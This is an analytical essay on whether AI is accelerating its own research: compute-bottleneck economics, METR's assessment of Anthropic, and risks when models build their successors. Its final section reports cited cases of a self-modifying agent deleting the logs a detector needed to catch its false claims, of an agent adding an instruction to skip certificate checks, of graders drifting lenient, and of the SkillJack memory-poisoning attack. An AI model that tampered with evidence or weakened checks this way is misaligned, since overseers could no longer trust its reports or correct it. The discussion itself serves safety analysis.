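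How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing power for experiments *K* and research labour *L* into research output *F* with a formula that economists often use for this:

*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

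γ is the weight of computing power. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula reduces to

*F* = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

When *K* and *L* are both 1, *F* is also 1. If *L* then increases while *K* stays fixed, the term 0.5/*L* shrinks towards zero but 0.5/*K* stays at 0.5, so even unlimited research labour would at most double research output, from 1 to 2.

| σ | Output with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times | Upper limit |
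|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | None |

A bottleneck can therefore still allow a large acceleration. At σ = 0.8, the limit is 16 times the original output, which would transform AI research. The limit also depends on the weights. If computing power had two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the limit at σ = 0.5 would fall from 2 to 1.5 times the original output.

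Whitfill and Wu work out what each possibility means for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, researchers can work around the shortage, for example by designing experiments more carefully, and λ/β still decides the outcome. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights, an explosion would require λ/2 to exceed β, which it doesn't at the average values that Chan and colleagues use (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01). If σ is below 1, research output hits a limit while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress could then accelerate without end only if β were negative, so that ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

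Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will buy hardly any more per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of computing power leads companies to use about six times as much of it per employee, and limited computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

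They then assumed instead that researchers need to run experiments near the scale of the latest models, since larger models may need larger experiments. The relevant quantity is then research computing power divided by the computing power used for training. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

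The two versions give opposite answers for the same companies because they price different things. One prices a single calculation, which became much cheaper while wages rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if it could replace researchers. The other prices an experiment at the scale of the latest models, which became more expensive faster than wages rose. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments even though researchers had become relatively cheaper, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

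Neither number deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had a reported ratio of research to training computing power only for OpenAI in 2024, so they had to assume that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of the research and development computing power and final training runs only 10%. The two estimates may differ partly because they define research differently. A wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio varied between companies or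 over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The more pessimistic estimate deserves some weight despite its poor data. If only raw computing power mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should have barely changed the first estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. However, researchers often extrapolate from small experiments to large ones, and Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If people need a run a hundredth the size of a huge model to predict its behaviour, an AI that needed only a thousandth would get ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips.

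Progress may also depend on enlarging training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past software improvements helped mainly at large scale, so progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. If a company stopped enlarging its training runs, some of its better algorithms might bring little benefit. But companies may have found such improvements because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others.

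Hardware wouldn't stay fixed either. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Better AI also earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. They expect these economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Local opposition can slow them further, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Treating hardware as fixed is a reasonable simplification for a burst of progress lasting some months, but a poor one for a decade.

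### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, avoid having to choose a value for σ. They ask whether AI is already strong enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software > 1

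The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the basic model. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both at roughly threefold a year, which gives a return of 1, below the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Based on the effect of using more computing power in training, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

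The remaining factor is the response of research to capability, or how much extra research effort a company gets from each additional point. The loop sustains itself only if doubling software efficiency at least doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

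The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if that is accurate, it is only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

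They also think fourfold is very probably an overestimate. Thomas Kwa, writing in METR's *Notes* in July 2026, inferred that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled individual researchers' productivity, based on the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic. A doubling over the same 16 points would be a gain of about 4% per point. Making engineers more productive also doesn't raise research output by the same proportion, because research needs computing power too.

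Yet this conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look, because the 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times its original level over the last six. The gain would have been 4% per point at first and 18% per point later, and the later rate is above the threshold. These figures are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues do think the response is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

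The threshold could also be wrong. They assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they list other estimates as high as tenfold. If the true figure were tenfold and research effort grew as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, below the 9% they infer from Anthropic's staff. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had increased 100-fold in six months.

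All these figures describe companies in which people still make most of the important decisions. In the basic model, AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration today could therefore become much stronger if AI took over the last tasks that only people can do. The calculation is good evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration has been under way since coding agents arrived, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did all the research.

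An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal computing power, and AI makes one 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. The whole process would be slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will be better at improving some parts of the work than others.

They also think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in "narrow" abilities than in "broad" ones. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where a program can check the result. A program can easily check an optimisation to training code, but not a judgement that an unusual research direction deserves two years of work. Progress in AI software, mathematics and programming might therefore accelerate while AI became only gradually more useful in medicine or government. That would limit some of the benefits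 and some of the dangers, though it might not limit cyberattacks, whose results are relatively easy to check.

### Naam's objection

Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself than Cunningham and colleagues do. He estimates that it would need to be 5–10 times stronger. Their central figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong, or between three and four times as strong if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity. Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability produces a smaller increase in the speed of research, and that faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign in September 2026 that AI progress was accelerating, and he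 later argued that large groups of agents achieve less than many people believe.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support part of this. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find.

Diminishing returns alone don't determine whether research would keep speeding up. In the accelerating case with λ = 1.2, ideas also become harder to find, and every doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress speeds up anyway because the supply of research labour grows even faster. Both sides should expect each improvement to cost more while companies pay human researchers and buy more chips, so rising costs don't show what would happen once better software made researchers cheaper. Naam's remark about groups of agents is more relevant, because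 if a thousand agents mostly repeat one another's work, then λ is low.

Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect that research would keep speeding up. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has suddenly become very good at, with many overlooked improvements that a persistent enough researcher could find. He may well be right about the next stretch of progress, but overlooked improvements eventually run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI working alone on an optimisation problem may soon stop finding much, and they count this among the best evidence against an acceleration. AI researchers also often need a data centre to test an idea, which mathematicians rarely do.

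METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, which contradicts Naam's observation that there was no acceleration. Smith cautions that METR's report relies on the company's own index of capability and on data that nobody else can see. The doubling could also come from a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, so Naam's conclusion could still be right. Naam acknowledges that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

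His case is strongest on computing power and money. If σ is well below 1, he will be right about software alone even if he has underestimated how quickly agents improve.

### What to measure

How much research a better model adds matters most. There are at least rough estimates of how quickly software improves and how much that raises capability, but Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about this next step. Tracking it would also reveal a bottleneck as it developed, because if experiments held research back, each new model would add less research than the last. The value of σ determines how quickly that would happen.

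A company could use a randomised trial to measure how much a newer model speeds up its research. Some teams would get the newest model and others an older one, with the same computing power for experiments, and the company would compare how much progress they made on real training problems. Counting lines of code or asking engineers how productive they feel can't replace this, because neither shows whether the next model arrives sooner.

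A company could estimate σ itself by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour, or simply asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Asking about doubling might not reveal much, because twice the labour raises output by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, and few managers could guess that precisely. With ten times the labour, the figures are 82% and 333%. An experiment could test an increase that large by running ten times as many AI agents, though not by hiring ten times as many people.

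The response of research to capability can also be estimated from companies' accounts. Under some simplifying assumptions, it equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a value of 0.15 to 0.3 for this measure from somewhat dated studies. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. There are no public data on this share, though a company could publish it without revealing anything about its methods. OpenAI's 100-fold increase concerns only a share of computing power, which must have started at 1% or less because no share can exceed 100%.

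Ord shows that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of growth whether a process will explode, because a loop that is weak now may strengthen later and a strong one may run into a limit. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster and faster without reaching infinity by any particular date, even though the first months look like the start of an explosion. Measurements of intelligence are also noisy, and near the threshold a small error changes the forecast completely. It would help to know how the loop's strength is changing and how far companies can shorten each generation. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the later training on problems whose answers a program can check.

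## What has been measured inside AI companies

Outsiders can't make most of these measurements because the data stay inside the companies. METR has come closest, with an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic (12 August to 29 October). The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

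Anthropic shared with METR its test scores for unreleased models, the amount of computing power used in training, headcounts, internal surveys, and records of how much code its staff produced and how much it spent on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's account at length, says Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in only a few cases. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

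### How METR arrived at a doubling

The evidence that METR could publish consists largely of test scores. METR analyzed the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that they began rising faster around October 2025. Since then, they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result depends heavily on three unreleased models. They finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and are better than anything the public has seen. Anthropic had already reported a speedup of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The unreleased models continue the steeper line, which makes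 it much harder to argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR's overall judgement has a wider range. It thinks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The investigators disagreed, though most settled on about two. METR had reason to find a clear acceleration surprising, since ideas get harder to find and past progress depended on ever more computing power, so the investigators were at least not confirming an assumption they had started with.

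METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with different sets of tests and without certain models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes work on AI risk, reports that nearly every version gave a result of about two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the lowest result as 1.1 and the highest as 2.9.

### Reasons to prefer a lower figure

Ord thinks the same scores could show an acceleration of only about 1.4 times. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. In the example above, 5 of the year's 19 points might be the jump and 14 the underlying pace. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR has other, more important reasons for believing in a doubling, and that the test scores are only the part Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted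 evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but everyone else has only the scores, which are consistent with either 1.4 or a doubling.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its earlier pace would be a misleading baseline. For example, if other companies were gaining 13 points a year while Anthropic gained 10, Anthropic's recent 19 points would be 1.9 times its own earlier pace but less than 1.5 times theirs. Part of the increase would then come from Anthropic reaching a normal pace, which has little to do with AI improving itself. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check this with public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but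 says he came away convinced, according to 80,000 Hours.

The most serious limit is that the finding covers only well-specified tasks, mostly ones with answers that are easy to check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how AECI differs from Epoch's index. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. He thinks coding is the better thing to watch because it matters more for starting a feedback loop. That seems right for estimating how soon AI could speed up research, but with that focus we can infer little from a doubling on AECI about how quickly AI is improving at medicine or at running a business.

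The index could also understate the pace of progress. METR notes that growth in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades. Some of the growth rates it examined had also risen further in recent months.

### What caused the speedup

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025. If that growth supplied 5 of the 10 points a year in the earlier period and continued at the same rate, it would still supply 5 points a year now. Compute could have made the line steeper only by growing faster, and METR saw the figures and found that this was not the explanation.

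A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of these could have kept it going for a year. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In the running example, AI would account for about 7 of the 9 extra points, so without it Anthropic would have gained about 12 points in the year instead of 19.

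Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and the remaining evidence is thin. Staff told METR that AI had sped up their areas a great deal. One had seen promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The line bends in late 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but METR believes that other causes played a large part then. The timing is therefore weak support for the claim that AI is the main cause a year later.

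In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

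Ball's objection is about the computing power that companies use to run models, which has grown enormously since METR's baseline period. In Hyperdimensional, he also reports the doubts of David Holtz, a colleague at OpenAI, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Between them, they said that the public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

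These objections are compatible with METR's 80%. If Anthropic runs ten times as many agents and they speed up its research, AI caused the speedup, but the speedup depended on spending more. Acceleration that depends on buying more chips every month would slow down when the money ran short, whereas the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would continue without any growth in staff or chips. METR saw what Anthropic spent on running agents, but the public can't tell how much of the doubling came with that spending. So the assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but not that the loop could already sustain itself.

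In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR found no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

### What Anthropic left out of the public version

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

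METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the question, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR's conclusion deserves some trust because its investigators had unusual access and little reason to expect the result, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

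McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement ETV Bharat carried, he said explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, but it does not appear to have done so by the end of November.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. She first works out how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled.

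AI capability depends on training compute and on software, meaning better algorithms and designs that get more out of each unit of compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to more than double for overall progress to double. Suppose capability had been rising 10 points a year, with 5 from compute and 5 from software. To reach 20 points a year with compute still adding 5, software would have to add 15, three times its earlier contribution. If software had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to progress 2.5 times as fast.

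Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which in the standard model means that research speed rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed of software progress would therefore take nine times as much labour. Because the acceleration is uncertain, she gives a range of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate of today's figure to about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

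This is as if each researcher could think, read, write and hold meetings ten times as fast. It differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way.

The estimate is very sensitive to METR's finding. The next table applies her assumptions to several speeds. It assumes that software supplied half of the earlier progress and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

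| Overall progress, compared with before | Software progress needed | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

If Ord's 1.4 is right, AI need only make researchers about three times as fast, which is much easier to reconcile with other estimates. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speedup very unlikely. Kwa (2026) inferred a speedup of more than two from Anthropic's merged code, but he assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with him. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report, but this adds little support because she derived hers from the doubling and METR considers the staff's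 answers very weak evidence.

The doubling bears on the dispute about experiments. If computing power were as severe a bottleneck as in the earlier σ = 0.5 example, unlimited labour could at most double research output, and software progress could never triple. Either the need for experiments limits research less than in that example, or Anthropic's supply of computing power for experiments has grown faster than before, or the true acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

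Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two years' worth of progress first taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving continued forever, all the steps after the first would fit into a single year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months). Bostrom's 18-month model has the same kind of curve.

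As the table shows, going from twice to four times the old pace would require AI to make researchers 49 times as fast instead of nine, and more than that once the easy ideas had gone. Better models might provide this speedup, since each one makes people faster and can take over more of their tasks. But METR has measured only one change of pace, which doesn't show that another will follow, and the extrapolation assumes that such changes will keep happening at ever shorter intervals. It is useful as a warning of how fast progress could become, but it is weak evidence that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date.

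Some well-informed people take the assessment more seriously. Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speedup in 2026, wrote that he had been seriously wrong and that the assessment made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed what two of them say about automated research. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and answer options that were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the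 danger of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that much of the other evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because, after Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had reported it automating a key field. That evidence was a sound reason not to worry about Opus 4.6, but it wouldn't apply to a better model.

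METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers a report from August and was published alongside the assessment. Its main question was the acceleration that the February report had overlooked. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold, which is roughly the point at which AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

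In August, Anthropic told the public that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was literally true, but the margin of error was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

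In both cases METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about present danger but criticized how the company had supported or presented it. Someone who read only Anthropic's reports would have been roughly right about the immediate risk but would have underestimated the pace of change, which matters more for recursive self-improvement.

### How much of the research AI does by itself

Unlike the acceleration factor, which measures speed, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research tasks that Claude mostly does itself. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from almost nothing early in the year. Suppose every task took the same time, and Claude made that 26% instantaneous while people did the other 74% at their old speed. Research would then be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That isn't enough for a doubling, so most of METR's speedup would have to come from tasks that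 people still lead with Claude's help. The staff METR interviewed gave the same account.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The index has risen fast, but AI presumably took over the easiest tasks first, and we can't tell from the rising share of tasks whether the last few are much harder than the rest.

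OpenAI has made a third kind of claim, about the level of work its systems can do. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, the intern's work is AI-assisted research. OpenAI's next goal, with a target date of March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

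In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from real work should make people doubt the steepest forecasts. He compares those forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. In OpenAI's real research work, he finds, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's time horizon would predict. Research is messier than the tidy, machine-markable tasks that benchmarks favour.

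This is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour benchmark score as 16 hours of real research. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do, because usage records also depend on what people choose to delegate. If a researcher splits a project into twenty short requests, the records will contain twenty short tasks, even if the model could have done the whole project. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His findings and METR's could both be right if many short pieces of assistance add up to a large speedup.

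### Research without a clear right answer

In a closed loop, AI would have to define tasks as well as complete well-defined ones quickly. The most direct test is a small study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' attempts.

METR added tests of judgement to its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, and METR has had to add tasks that would take people far longer than any in its original set. The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design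 new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The failure to design useful tests matters for the closed loop because an AI that develops its own successor has to decide how to tell whether the successor is better. METR's evidence suggests that the public models can't yet do this well. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks and that researchers need to do much more work to understand it. Anthropic's unreleased models may do better, and its tests of its models' suggested next steps indicate that judgement may improve along with everything else. But the results rule out inferring from a doubling on AECI that judgement has improved at the same rate.

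### Assistance and the closed loop

The evidence for large and growing assistance from AI is strong. METR's judgement, the test scores and the staff interviews all support this, and even the sceptical reading of the scores implies a 1.4-fold speedup. The size of the speedup is much less certain, because the best evidence for a full doubling is in the redacted pages.

There is very little evidence of a closed loop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI still cannot develop its successor by itself, but might before long. METR heard of early signs that AI was contributing independently to several parts of the training process. These signs deserve attention, but nobody has published how large the contributions are.

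A higher acceleration factor would not show that the loop was closing, because people could still choose every direction while working ten times as fast with AI. And if Anthropic's staff gradually stopped questioning Claude's proposals, the company's AECI scores might keep rising at the same rate, and the index would not show that people had stopped making the decisions.

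## Whether each new system would keep the safe behaviour of the last

A model that helps build its successor may pass on its flaws along with its abilities. Capability scores don't show whether safe behaviour carries over, since a model can become better at programming and more willing to cheat at the same time. Anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to go well therefore needs a reason to think each system will pass on its good behaviour, or that somebody will notice in time when one doesn't.

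### How one model shapes the next

Training data is the most direct way for one model to pass unsafe behaviour to the next. Suppose a model writes a million programming examples for its successor and leaves out a security check in a few thousand of them. The successor may learn to leave it out too. A developer can search the data for such mistakes, and can record which model wrote each example so that it can remove a faulty model's work later. But deleting the data may not undo what a system has already learned from it. Pu and colleagues describe an attack called SkillJack, which plants false experiences in an agent's memory. The agent turns them into reusable skills, which can survive the deletion of the original records.

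A model that grades answers can influence its successor even if people write all the questions, because training reinforces whatever earns high marks. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. In another, a grader evolved together with the skills it was grading, and one of its measures gave a pass in almost every case after researchers removed the grader's fixed reference points. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey, suggests having the old and new graders mark the same saved answers. If the new grader gives higher marks, its standard is lower.

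A model that designs its successor's training tasks might keep setting the kinds of problem it already handles well, so its weaknesses would go untested in the next model too. It might also set problems whose answers it gets wrong. Pu and colleagues report that when one AI set tasks and another solved them, the two could increasingly agree on incorrect answers. A developer who measured success by their agreement would mistake this for progress. Testing with problems from another source, or with problems whose answers a program can check, would expose the mistake.

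Code can carry a flaw through many versions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave the self-modifying system Hyperagents some practice tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for. The system's meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they had never seen, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

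Better software tests would catch some such changes. A method called TeSearch looks for small but demanding sets of tests. On one coding agent, its tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour and missed the other 40.1%. The project's own tests rejected 25.3%. TeSearch's tests also wrongly rejected 4% of the revisions that didn't change the agent's behaviour.

The current model may also judge the test results that determine which successor the company uses. Gong and colleagues describe two candidate updates, one that takes harmful actions 10% of the time and one that takes them 30% of the time. Choosing at random would give an average of 20%. A judge that scores only task completion might always choose the second, raising the rate from 20% to 30% although neither candidate has become more dangerous.

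A candidate system can also tamper with the evidence used to judge it. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, removed the log entries that a hidden detector needed to catch false claims of tool use, but didn't correct the fault. Developers can guard against this by keeping the tests, the logs and the final decision where the system can't change them.

### Twenty handovers in a row

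Even a fairly reliable handover becomes unreliable when a company repeats it often enough. If each handover preserves the intended behaviour with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* in a row do so with probability *p*^*n*. For twenty handovers,

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67 and 0.999^20 ≈ 0.98

To be 95% sure that all twenty handovers succeed, a developer could accept only about a 1 in 390 chance of failure at each one. Nobody has measured *p* for the models companies are building now, so these figures show only how quickly small risks add up.

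Checks can greatly improve the odds. In the next table, 2% of handovers would fail without checks, each check catches 90% of the failures, and the company repairs every failure it catches before using the new model.

| Checks on each handover | Failures that get through | Chance that all twenty succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 66.8% |
| One | 0.2% | 96.1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.02% | 99.6% |
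| Two, with mostly the same errors | 0.16% | 96.8% |

In the last row, the second check misses 80% of the failures that the first one missed, so it adds less than one percentage point. This may well happen when one AI model checks another, because two copies of a model have the same weights, and two models from one company probably learned from much of the same data. A person, a program that checks answers or a model from another company would be more likely to make different mistakes.

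Repair can also happen after a handover. Suppose that a sound system has a 2% chance of producing a flawed successor, and that at each later handover somebody has a 50% chance of removing an existing flaw. The chance that the latest system is sound then settles at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02) ≈ 96%

and stays there however long the chain becomes. But the chance that all twenty systems were sound is still only 67%. Late repair is good enough if a flawed system does limited damage in the meantime. It offers little protection against a system that escapes its developer's control, and it may fail altogether if the flawed system is also responsible for the repairs.

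The handovers may not be independent of one another either. Suppose a training method has a 98% chance of working for every generation and a 2% chance of working for none. The chance that all twenty handovers succeed would then be 98%, rather than the 67% for twenty independent handovers. A long chain can therefore be safer than multiplying the chances suggests if the same cause affects every generation. Two checks on one handover are still less useful if the same cause affects both.

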